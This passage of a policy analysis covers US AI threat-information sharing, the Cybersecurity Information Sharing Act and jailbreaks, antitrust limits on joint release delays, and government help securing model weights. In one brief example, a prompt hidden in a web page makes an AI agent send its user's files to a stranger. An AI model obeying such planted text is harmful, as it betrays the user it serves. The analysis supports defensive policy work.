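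Companies can also share threat information without the government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, announced an agreement in March 2025 for developers to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Coalition for Secure AI, which includes universities and civil society organisations, focuses on defensive methods and open-source tools.

Mitch and colleagues cite research suggesting that small, trusted groups can pass on warnings faster and keep them relevant. Such groups may also suit companies that are reluctant to tell the government about an incident. However, their members can share only what they know. In the invented case, the Forum could have warned other developers about the fake login page, but probably nobody there would have known who made it.

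### The AI-ISAC

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) normally serves one sector, such as water, finance or health care. The July 2025 action plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director to establish an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, because the government thinks AI security affects every sector.

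A recent problem at American banks shows why sharing threat information might help. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, write in a letter of 17 November 2026 that major banks have reported unauthorised AI agents getting into customer accounts (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Sometimes a bank can't tell whether the customer sent the agent. The agent's developer may be able to tell from its usage records, so the bank needs a quick way to ask.

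Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, told reporters that the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were considering a couple of options and how to balance government and industry leadership. Andersen didn't want to duplicate what companies already had or, CyberScoop reported, create a government body that ran in parallel with industry's efforts. The government has apparently not announced a launch since then.

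A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), an October press release, announced the organisation, which is based at Kennedy Space Center in Florida and belongs to the International Association of Certified ISAOs. (An ISAO, or information sharing and analysis organization, does much the same work as an ISAC but doesn't have to be organised by sector.) In the press release, the organisation promises threat intelligence and round-the-clock monitoring. It is separate from the federal center, which Andersen still described as undecided more than three months later.

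### Does the information help?

Mitch and colleagues at RAND concluded from 17 interviews, held between January and March 2025, that federal information sharing often falls short. Interviewees said the information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that there were too many agencies to deal with. The finding is plausible but rests on thin evidence, since the team cites an interview with one industry expert and a 2015 Congressional Research Service paper for these complaints.

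Older evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the department had made limited progress in improving information sharing during 2017 and 2018. Mitch and colleagues cite that report for their claim that many federal platforms either got little use from industry or did not improve the quality of the information.

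They also cite a 2019 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of companies in North America and the United Kingdom that use threat intelligence. Only 17% of respondents named ISACs or ISAOs as their main source, and 15% to 18% named a government programme. These figures cover only main sources, so other respondents may still have received useful information from government or the ISACs.

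More threat information can make a company less safe if its security team can't check every warning. Suppose a team can check 50 warnings a day and receives 50, of which 5 matter. It catches all 5. A new government channel then adds 150 warnings, of which 3 matter, and the team can't tell in advance which ones are important. It can still check only 50 of the 200 warnings, so on average it catches 2 of the 8 that matter.

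These numbers are invented, but Mitch and colleagues raise the same worry about crowding out. They want AI companies and government agencies to talk before anyone decides whether to build a new platform. Companies would explain what they need, and agencies would explain what they can share or collect.

### A new center or an existing one?

The cheapest option is probably the IT-ISAC, which already serves the information technology industry. It has special interest groups for parts of that industry, such as data centres, and Mitch and colleagues suggest that it could add one for frontier developers. Such a group would help with attacks on the developers themselves, like the attempted theft above. It would help less when someone uses AI to attack a hospital or a bank, since hospitals and banks have their own ISACs.

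A separate AI-ISAC could connect developers with those other sectors and brief the government on what they find. But companies would have to join and trust another body, and many earlier platforms struggled to attract members and earn their trust. Mitch and colleagues would support one only if AI companies showed strong demand for it. They also suggest an ISAO for the industry's suppliers, such as hardware vendors.

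CISA might be able to bring in AI developers through its existing structures for critical infrastructure. In July 2026 it created a set of advisory councils called ANCHOR-CI, initially for two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The councils replace an older framework that the administration had scrapped. According to CyberScoop, CISA can now call meetings quickly about new cyber threats, and its director can add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop it was an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would be an improvement.

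How much companies share depends largely on whether they trust CISA. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, says that CISA must rebuild trust lost under the previous homeland security secretary. It wants CISA to publish clear rules on who can join and how it chooses members, because companies are more willing to share sensitive information when they understand who will see it.

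Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has proposed an AI threat fusion center that would cover biological as well as cyber threats. A fusion center brings together analysts who would otherwise each see only part of a threat. For example, a developer might notice that a customer keeps asking how to make a pathogen more contagious. IT security specialists can't judge how serious this is, and the people who can may need classified information.

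The wider scope would also make the center harder to run, because cyber warnings are frequent and useful to many companies, while biological warnings would presumably be rare and very few people should see the details.

For theft and hacking, a new group inside the IT-ISAC looks like the better first step, because it could start soon and would show whether developers use it. For biological threats, the fusion center fits better than either kind of ISAC.

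### Who should lead?

Mitch and colleagues recommend that one agency act as the main contact for AI companies. They mention CAISI as a candidate but think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to work that depends on intelligence. The NSA has the most intelligence of the three, though much of it is too secret to share widely. CISA has the broadest contacts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, CISA is the national coordinator for the security of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and oversees the partnerships between government and companies in those sectors.

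But CISA has shrunk. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA would normally have led the work on how such a model could help critical infrastructure companies defend themselves, but the administration had slashed its funding. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said in May that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take part in the planning, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). In late June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin called the agency "about half-staffed" and promised to refill about 600 jobs, The Record reported.

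The White House then gave part of the coordinating role to Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", the group under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its duties include coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure providers, which overlaps heavily with CISA's job. Trump announced the group's leaders on 4 October 2026. Besides Clayton, they are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel office, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

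The next day, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen". In November, experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*). CISA still helps run the clearinghouse, and the task force is supposed to coordinate with CISA's parent department. But the task force gives companies one more office to consider calling when they find a suspicious AI agent on their networks.

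Some members of Congress want CISA to have a central role again. Cantwell and Rounds asked Clayton to bring in CISA and NIST and to assign each agency its responsibilities. Two House Democrats, Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson, reintroduced a bill on 8 October to create an AI task force inside CISA. The task force would review existing work, advise organisations on threats and brief Congress twice a year, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. These duties would not make CISA the main contact for AI companies.

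The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The government could then name a lead agency and define which companies belong to the sector. Kolasky expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to be designated as critical infrastructure eventually. ARI also wants Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards, which would go well beyond information sharing. The president could name a contact agency without the designation or the standards.

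The task force has also discussed information sharing. At a meeting on 12 November, the Pentagon's Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, CNA reported. Members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat data was due to expire a month later. After the December meeting with the accord's signers, the White House announced dates only for audits, board reviews and internal controls.

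The task force may also recommend compulsory reporting. Under its charter, the group will reportedly consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. It has 120 days to report to Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would make the second step of the invented case compulsory, but the government would still have to decide which agency receives the report.

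## What legal protection does information sharing need?

A company that shares threat information wants assurance that customers, regulators and competitors won't use that information against it. In the United States, most of that assurance comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). The Act covers ordinary hacking well, but it is unclear how far it covers the misuse of AI models. It doesn't let developers agree on when to release their models. It was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December.

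### Why lawyers may advise silence

In the invented example, an engineer typed her password into a fake login page. Her company's lawyers could give several reasons for not reporting this to CISA. The company would be admitting that somebody got in, which would help a customer who wanted to sue. A regulator might treat the report as evidence of poor security. A journalist or a rival could request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records.

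The contents of shared data may also create legal problems. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) points out that this data often includes personal or proprietary information about the people and companies an intrusion affected. A company that hands over a customer's files could break a privacy law. If it describes how it guards its model weights, those methods could lose trade secret protection, which lasts only while they stay secret. Warning other developers directly also means talking to competitors, which antitrust lawyers tend to discourage.

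Even a small chance of an expensive lawsuit may be enough to stop a company from sharing a warning, because most of the benefit goes to other companies.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". As Congress originally defined it in the U.S. Code (2017), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

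- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weaknesses
- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one
- a method of defeating a security control
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the remote control of a hacked system
- the harm an incident caused or could cause
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

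A defensive measure is a technique, device or other step that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that damage or enter other people's systems without their consent, so a filter that blocks an attacker's emails would count, but breaking into the attacker's computer would not. The current U.S. Code defines these terms in a separate section.

The U.S. Code protects a company only if it shares for a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect an information system or the information on it. Before sharing an indicator, the company must check it for personal information unrelated to the threat and remove any it knows is about a specific person, or use software that does this. It must also keep the data secure and respect any limits the original sharer placed on its use.

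Legal protection also depends on which agency receives the information. To be sure of protection from lawsuits, a company sending an indicator to the federal government by email, web form or automated feed generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. Exceptions cover follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and a regulated company's communications with its own regulator about a threat. The president can name another agency to run a second channel, but the U.S. Code excludes the Pentagon, including the NSA. An AI company that first emails an NSA analyst may therefore have weaker protection than one that emails CISA, which is part of Homeland Security. This counts against making the NSA the industry's main contact, unless companies still send their reports through Homeland Security.

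A company that meets the conditions gets the following protections.

| Worry | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims over the sharing or receipt of the information | Customers can still sue over the security failure itself |
| Regulators | Governments can't use the information to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities | It can inform new cybersecurity rules |
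| Public records requests | Governments must withhold the information | Disclosure remains possible in a criminal case where the law requires it |
| Trade secrets and legal privilege | Giving the information to the federal government doesn't waive either | The company must mark proprietary information as such for it to count as proprietary |
| Antitrust | Companies may exchange indicators, defensive measures and help against cyber threats | The exchange must serve a cybersecurity purpose |

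The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), treats the risk of litigation as especially important. (Lawyers often call the Act "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA.) The firm stresses that the Act overrides conflicting laws, so a company doesn't have to check each state's rules before it sends a warning.

Under the U.S. Code, the Act creates no duty to share an indicator, or to warn anyone or act after receiving one.

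### Three test cases

An intruder's network address almost certainly qualifies as an indicator, since it helps to identify the attack. A company can share the address even though it might lead to a specific person, because it relates directly to the threat. An engineer's name probably doesn't help anyone defend themselves, so the company should leave it out.

A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, usually called a jailbreak, is harder to classify. The Act counts "a method of defeating a security control" as an indicator, but its definition of a security control covers only controls that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. If an attacker hides a prompt in a web page and it makes an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger, the prompt is very likely an indicator, because the safeguard it defeated was meant to protect those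 files.

A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent leaves the developer's computers working as before and leaks nobody's data. The safeguard it bypasses was there to protect the public, not the computers. A lawyer could argue that the prompt damaged the system's integrity by making it do something its developer had forbidden, but the argument is strained. Prompts that get a model to write malware fall somewhere in between, because the malware threatens other people's systems and sharing the prompt could help protect those systems.

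The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes any action that "solely involves" a violation of consumer terms of service. This exclusion may cover a jailbreak from a personal account but not one from a business customer. Congress wrote the Act's definitions in 2015, long before AI jailbreaks were a concern, and it is unclear from the text how they apply.

A user's suspected biological weapons research is not an indicator, at least if the user has only asked a chatbot about pathogens, because the danger is to people and no information system is under attack. The Act does allow government to use an indicator to respond to a specific threat of death, including one from a weapon of mass destruction, but that provision applies only to information that already qualifies as an indicator.

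The developer can still report the user, because the Act doesn't limit otherwise lawful reports of suspected crimes. But the developer would have to rely on other laws, which may be less generous. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts when certain online services may give the government the contents of customers' messages, with an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. It is also unclear how far that law applies to AI chatbots, and a few strange questions about viruses may not count as an emergency.

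So the Act's protections are strongest for information about theft and hacking, and weakest for information about the biological misuse that a wider threat fusion center would handle. Congress would probably have to give such a center its own legal protections.

### Is the Act still in force?

Congress set the Act to expire after about ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. The law that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again for a few days before Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. On 2 September, he signed a stopgap funding law that extended it to 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text for that last extension, only changes the expiry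 date.

The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that Congress had not passed a new funding law as of 3 December. Another stopgap looked likely. But the Act has its own expiry date, so Congress would also have to extend it expressly.

Wiley Rein describes the February 2026 extension as retroactive to the original expiry in 2025. That should protect companies that shared information during the gaps, although they couldn't have counted on it at the time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) argues that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan.

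After the Act first lapsed, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that companies might share less information. But the lapses appear to have had only a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. This is some evidence that companies can manage without the Act for a few weeks, especially if they expect Congress to renew it. We can infer little from it about what they would do if the protection disappeared permanently.

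The Act's protections may also matter more now. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry associations that say Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on those protections. The associations were lobbying for an extension, so they had a reason to put it strongly. Still, the claim is plausible, because a company would hesitate to share details of an unpatched flaw without legal protection.

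A longer extension has support in both parties. The House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, define AI, and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep this provision. Defining AI wouldn't by itself make every jailbreak an indicator, because the definition of a security control would also have to change.

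The Senate's version of the defence bill stalled in July over the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has separately held up a clean extension because he wants Congress to address free speech concerns.

### Private meetings and their limits

Officials and companies also need to talk, and federal law generally requires groups that advise agencies to open their meetings and records to the public. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempted it from these rules. Banks, utilities and other operators could then discuss their weaknesses with officials in private and give joint advice. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, and CISA created its successor, a set of councils called ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026.

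A company can be sued over what its staff say in a private meeting. CIPAC's exemption from openness rules didn't change that. Immunity from lawsuits takes an act of Congress, so a department can't grant it in the notice that founds a council. Companies at ANCHOR-CI meetings therefore still need the 2015 Act or some other law to protect them.

The Act would cover only part of a typical conversation. A weak procedure for checking contractors may count as a security vulnerability, since the definition includes processes and procedures. A plan to build a data centre abroad probably isn't covered. A cautious company might keep such plans to itself, or discuss them under a separate confidentiality agreement.

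### What may rival developers agree on?

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal almost regardless of the reason. For most others, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

Exchanging technical information about attacks carries fairly little antitrust risk. The Act exempts exchanges that meet its conditions, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers that compare tests for dangerous biological knowledge can't count on the exemption, but they would have a good case if they didn't share prices or business plans.

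An agreement to delay a release is much riskier. If two developers agree to hold back their new models for three months, customers have to wait for both, and a court might treat the agreement as a plain restriction of supply. Acting for the sake of safety may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The 2015 Act doesn't help either, because it doesn't permit rivals to exchange information about future competitive planning, which would presumably include release dates.

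Each developer can still delay its own model or publish the conditions under which it would. It can also make a separate arrangement with the government, as with the early access in the June 2026 order, so developers don't have to promise one another anything. But a separate arrangement doesn't assure a developer that its rivals will wait too.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, since a promise to wait would then need checks and a penalty, such as losing access to shared threat data. Antitrust authorities would be more suspicious of an agreement with penalties than of a loose promise, because penalties also hold cartels together.

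Congress could change this with a new exemption. If it only widened the Act's definitions to include dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards, developers could warn each other about a model that helps people make pathogens, but they still couldn't agree to delay its release without an exemption that covers the delay.

The Defense Production Act offers a possible model. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It is less clear whether a delay in releasing an AI model would qualify.

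### Collusion and users' data

Companies could use an exemption for release delays to protect their profits. Large developers might agree to wait until the slowest of them had caught up, or set a shared safety test that a start-up couldn't afford. A narrow exemption could reduce this risk by covering only delays that address a named danger, expiring after a fixed time and requiring officials to attend meetings about the delays.

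Secrecy makes collusion harder to detect. The public can't see the indicators that companies share with government, and officials aren't allowed to use them for antitrust enforcement. Investigators can still demand evidence from the companies in the usual way, but they first need a reason to investigate.

Users' complaint is about privacy. A chatbot conversation can reveal far more about a user than a network address does, and a developer that reports a jailbreak may be tempted to send the whole conversation. The company must remove personal information only if it knows that the information is personal and unrelated to the threat. The government can then use what it receives to investigate certain crimes, including identity theft, fraud and espionage.

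The Act does put limits on the government. Agencies must check indicators for unrelated personal information before passing them on, destroy such information promptly when they find it, and have procedures for notifying Americans whose data they have shared in violation of the Act. They must also review their privacy guidelines at least every two years, and officials who knowingly break the rules can face sanctions.

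These safeguards are useful, but they leave users relying on agencies to monitor their own compliance. A user can't successfully sue a company for sharing an indicator if the company followed the Act, and may never find out that it shared anything. If Congress extends the Act to jailbreaks, it should probably require developers to send only the relevant prompt and to leave out the user's identity unless it is part of the threat. The prompt alone would usually be enough for another developer to test its own model.

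## How can government help companies protect their models?

Government can write security standards, fund research into new defences, test a company's network for weaknesses by attacking it with the company's permission, and help vet its staff. Agencies already do much of this for defence contractors and a few other industries. Frontier developers need the help mainly to defend against foreign states. Most of the visible progress since 2025 has been on standards.

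### Why a company may not be able to stop a state

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a very expensive training run without paying for it. CSET expects that China could quickly adapt a stolen American model for its own purposes. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after DeepSeek's success, cites experts who put Chinese AI only seven to ten months behind, and a single theft could wipe out a lead that small.

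The most valuable target may be a model that its developer has not released to customers. If a model can do AI research by itself, a thief can use it to build the next one. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect such models to earn their developers more through internal research than through sales.

To steal a model, an attacker could hack into a company's systems, recruit an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery or break into a building. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring American technology. The chief executive of the security firm Irregular co-wrote a 2024 RAND study on the subject, and the firm's summary of it, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights.

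Thiergart and colleagues describe the worst case as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. These experts know techniques years ahead of anything public and can use access their state has built up over decades. Even a rich company with excellent engineers can't easily defend against methods it has never heard of. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, conclude that the US government must treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility rather than leave it to the developers as a business decision.

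### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

The 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each describes the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, or a company's own staff |
| SL4 | The routine operations of the most capable states |
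| SL5 | The same states when the target is a top priority |

The same intelligence agency can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but at SL5 it wants the model more. A company could therefore be safe enough at SL4 one year and badly exposed the next because its new model is better.

Companies may need their government's help most at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

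### Standards and their gaps

NIST writes security standards by publishing drafts, collecting comments from companies, academics and others, and revising until most of them agree. Companies don't have to follow the standards unless a law or contract requires it. NIST's main catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53, covers, for example, who may enter a building and which software may run on a server.

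Frontier developers don't follow one standard. Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of government, industry and RAND documents. They think this patchwork may weaken security.

To see what was missing, Mitch and colleagues took the 126 measures that Nevo and colleagues recommend for SL2 to SL4 and looked for them in five existing documents. These were SP 800-53, an international security standard, CISA's performance goals, the NSA's guidance on deploying AI, and the payment card industry's rules. Measures without a detailed standard included:

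- monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights
- limiting how fast a model's output can leave the system
- running software that repeatedly tries to smuggle the weights out, to test the defences
- setting decoys for intruders that most employees can't access
- vetting investors for foreign ownership or influence
- keeping four independent layers of security around the weights

A company may already do all of these things well, but nobody has agreed on what doing them well means, so an auditor has nothing to check against. Some of these measures may never become useful standards. One, for example, is to put preventing leaks ahead of the organisation's other goals, and it is hard to see how an auditor would measure that.

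NIST proposed AI supplements to SP 800-53 in August 2025, including one for developers. In October 2026, the NSA, NIST's AI center and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents (NSA, 2026), but it is not a standard for protecting model weights.

The most ambitious attempt has come from outside government. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded a year earlier. The security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA all contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft adds requirements to SP 800-53, so companies that already use the catalogue can see what they would have to change. The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

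Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that this schedule is tight for NIST's usual process. NIST has experimented with speeding up that process by publishing rough "zero drafts" early. But a hasty standard could leave out important views or fix a method in place before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

Both risks are greatest for chips and buildings, which take years to design and are expensive to replace. If a standard arrives after a chip's design is final, companies can't apply it until the next generation of chips. A sensible compromise would be for NIST to say early what result it wants (for example, that a server's administrator can't read the weights) and leave the method open until companies have tried several.

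### Confidential computing

A company can encrypt its weights in storage and while moving them between machines. But an ordinary chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy them then. Confidential computing seals off part of the hardware so that even the machine's administrator can't read the data inside.

The version Thiergart and colleagues want would work roughly as follows.

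1. The chip proves which chip it is and what software it is running, using a secret key built into the hardware.
2. The system that holds the weights checks this proof and sends them in encrypted form.
3. The chip decrypts the weights inside itself and runs the model.
4. The chip encrypts any data again before the rest of the machine can read it.

Current products don't fully protect model weights. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on the machine's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so an attacker who compromises that processor may get round the protection. Manufacturers also don't promise that their products will resist physical tampering. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak the weights, even if each is harmless by itself.

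Scale is another problem. When Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had used confidential computing across an entire frontier training run, and they expected the largest data centres to contain millions of AI chips within a few years. Chips constantly exchange data during training, so the system has to protect that traffic too, preferably without slowing it down much.

Joint research makes sense because the findings would help every developer, and a single company has little reason to pay for all of it. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government fund large trials. The Pentagon, which itself needs large-scale secure computing, could also test prototypes of tamper-resistant devices that hold a model's weights. CSET wants DARPA and IARPA, the defence and intelligence research agencies, to fund safer ways for customers to use a model over the internet, with the results free for anyone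 to adopt.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A company can help protect its model weights by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold them, because the weights are much larger than the text a model writes.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. With a cap of one megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than eleven days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing.

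A popular chatbot needs a higher cap on outgoing data. If 100,000 people are using it at once and each receives 50 fragments of text a second, at about 4 bytes per fragment, the service sends out 100,000 × 50 × 4 = 20 million bytes a second. A thief who could use all of that allowance would have the weights in 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. The cap then only delays the theft, so the company also has to check that the outgoing data is text for customers.

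Mitch and colleagues therefore recommend layered limits on output. Software watches for unauthorised copying and slows the output when it detects any. At higher security levels, the hardware also enforces a limit, which still holds if an intruder takes over the software. Because no existing standard covers these limits, Mitch and colleagues want interim guidance and pilot programmes to test them.

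Thiergart and colleagues avoid the chatbot problem by designing their network for research, training and use inside the company, with no connection to the outside. The weights sit in "enclaves", each in a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives. But training one model across several sites normally requires moving huge amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may be infeasible under their rules. One idea, which they call speculative, is to carry each day's updates between sites by hand.

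### Government red teams

A red team that tests a company's network tries to reach the model's weights, which is different from testing what the model can do. Google and Microsoft have their own teams for this, and Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outsiders for at least some of it.

Government teams can test a company's security using classified intelligence and more time than commercial testers usually take. Some study classified reports on how Chinese or Russian hackers operate, then imitate their methods. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, whereas Mitch and colleagues estimate from companies' websites that a commercial test usually lasts two or three months. The longer test is more realistic because frontier developers should worry about patient attackers.

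The NSA, CISA and the armed services all have such teams. They don't charge defence contractors or operators of critical infrastructure, and Mitch and colleagues want to extend the free service to frontier developers. The NSA defines its AI security center's mission as protecting national security systems and the defence industry, so a developer with no defence work may not currently qualify.

Before a test, the company and the agency would agree on its goals, its limits and who may see the findings. Afterwards the team would tell the company which weaknesses to fix first. If the company consented, the agency could publish the general lessons without naming it. The NSA and CISA published a similar summary in October 2023, listing ten common mistakes their teams had found in large organisations.

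Companies have reasons to refuse testing, which could expose trade secrets or customers' data, or interrupt a training run. It could also give officials a list of a company's weaknesses just as they are deciding whether to regulate it. Companies' fear of this probably grew in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. A month later, Hersman (2026) wrote in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that trust between the government and frontier developers was "running low".

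Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which the attackers work with the company's defenders and show them each step. This is less realistic, since the defenders know what is coming, but it gives both sides a chance to build trust. A promise not to use the findings for regulation, like the one in the 2015 Act, would reassure companies further. The promise would need an exception so that it doesn't protect a company that learns of a serious vulnerability and leaves it open.

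Staffing may be the tighter limit. Military red teams have long struggled to retain staff and meet demand, and CISA's team shrank in early 2025. A single team that spent eight months on each of five developers would need more than three years to test them all once. Government teams could more realistically run only the few hardest tests and leave the rest to commercial firms.

### Vetting staff

Technical defences help less against someone whose job requires access, and least when the secret is an idea. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), a study of the know-how behind better models, notes that a person can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent that kind of leak.

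Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting, with checks repeated every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Staff would fill in a form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. But companies can check the answers only against sources they may lawfully use, which usually won't show that an applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5.

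Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for government to help.

| Option | What government would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | Investigate staff in sensitive roles and keep monitoring them | Open only to US citizens |
| Tailored check | Look for particular risks, such as links to foreign spies, and let the company decide what to do | Needs new legal authority |
| Name screening | Compare a list of names with security databases and answer pass or fail | Databases may be wrong or out of date |

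The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most federal clearances, would carry out the first two. It already had a substantial backlog in 2025.

The third option has precedents in other industries. Port workers must pass identity, criminal and terrorism checks to get a credential. Chemical plants used to screen employees against the government's terrorist watchlist, and the programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism before it expired in 2023. These programmes are useful administrative models, but a researcher recruited by a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be on a terrorist watchlist. A scheme for AI companies would have to draw on counterintelligence records, which agencies guard more closely.

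Screening would also flag innocent people. Suppose a company screens 2,000 employees, 2 of whom are spies, with a check that catches half of the spies but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The check would flag 1 spy and about 20 innocent employees. If the company dismissed everyone who failed, about 95% of the people it dismissed would be innocent, so a failed check should lead to further investigation and a chance for the employee to respond.

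Foreign nationals have the most to lose from a clearance requirement. Dean Ball, who helped draft the 2025 action plan, estimates that they make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers. He gives this estimate in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, where he argues against nationalising those companies. If only people with clearances could work on the best models, developers would lose many of their researchers, and some might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad. The tailored check is better in this respect because it could cover people of any nationality.

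Even citizens with nothing to hide would give up some privacy. The task force's draft would require staff in the higher tiers to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept limits on their next job. State employment law also restricts some checks. California, for example, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. Mitch and colleagues want clear rules on how companies and agencies use and store the information they collect.

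These costs are easier to justify for the few people who can copy the weights than for a whole company, but it may be difficult to keep the group small. Thiergart and colleagues place their entire protected network inside secure rooms, where everyone, including researchers who never touch the weights, would need either top-tier vetting or a constant escort.

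## How does voluntary testing before release work?

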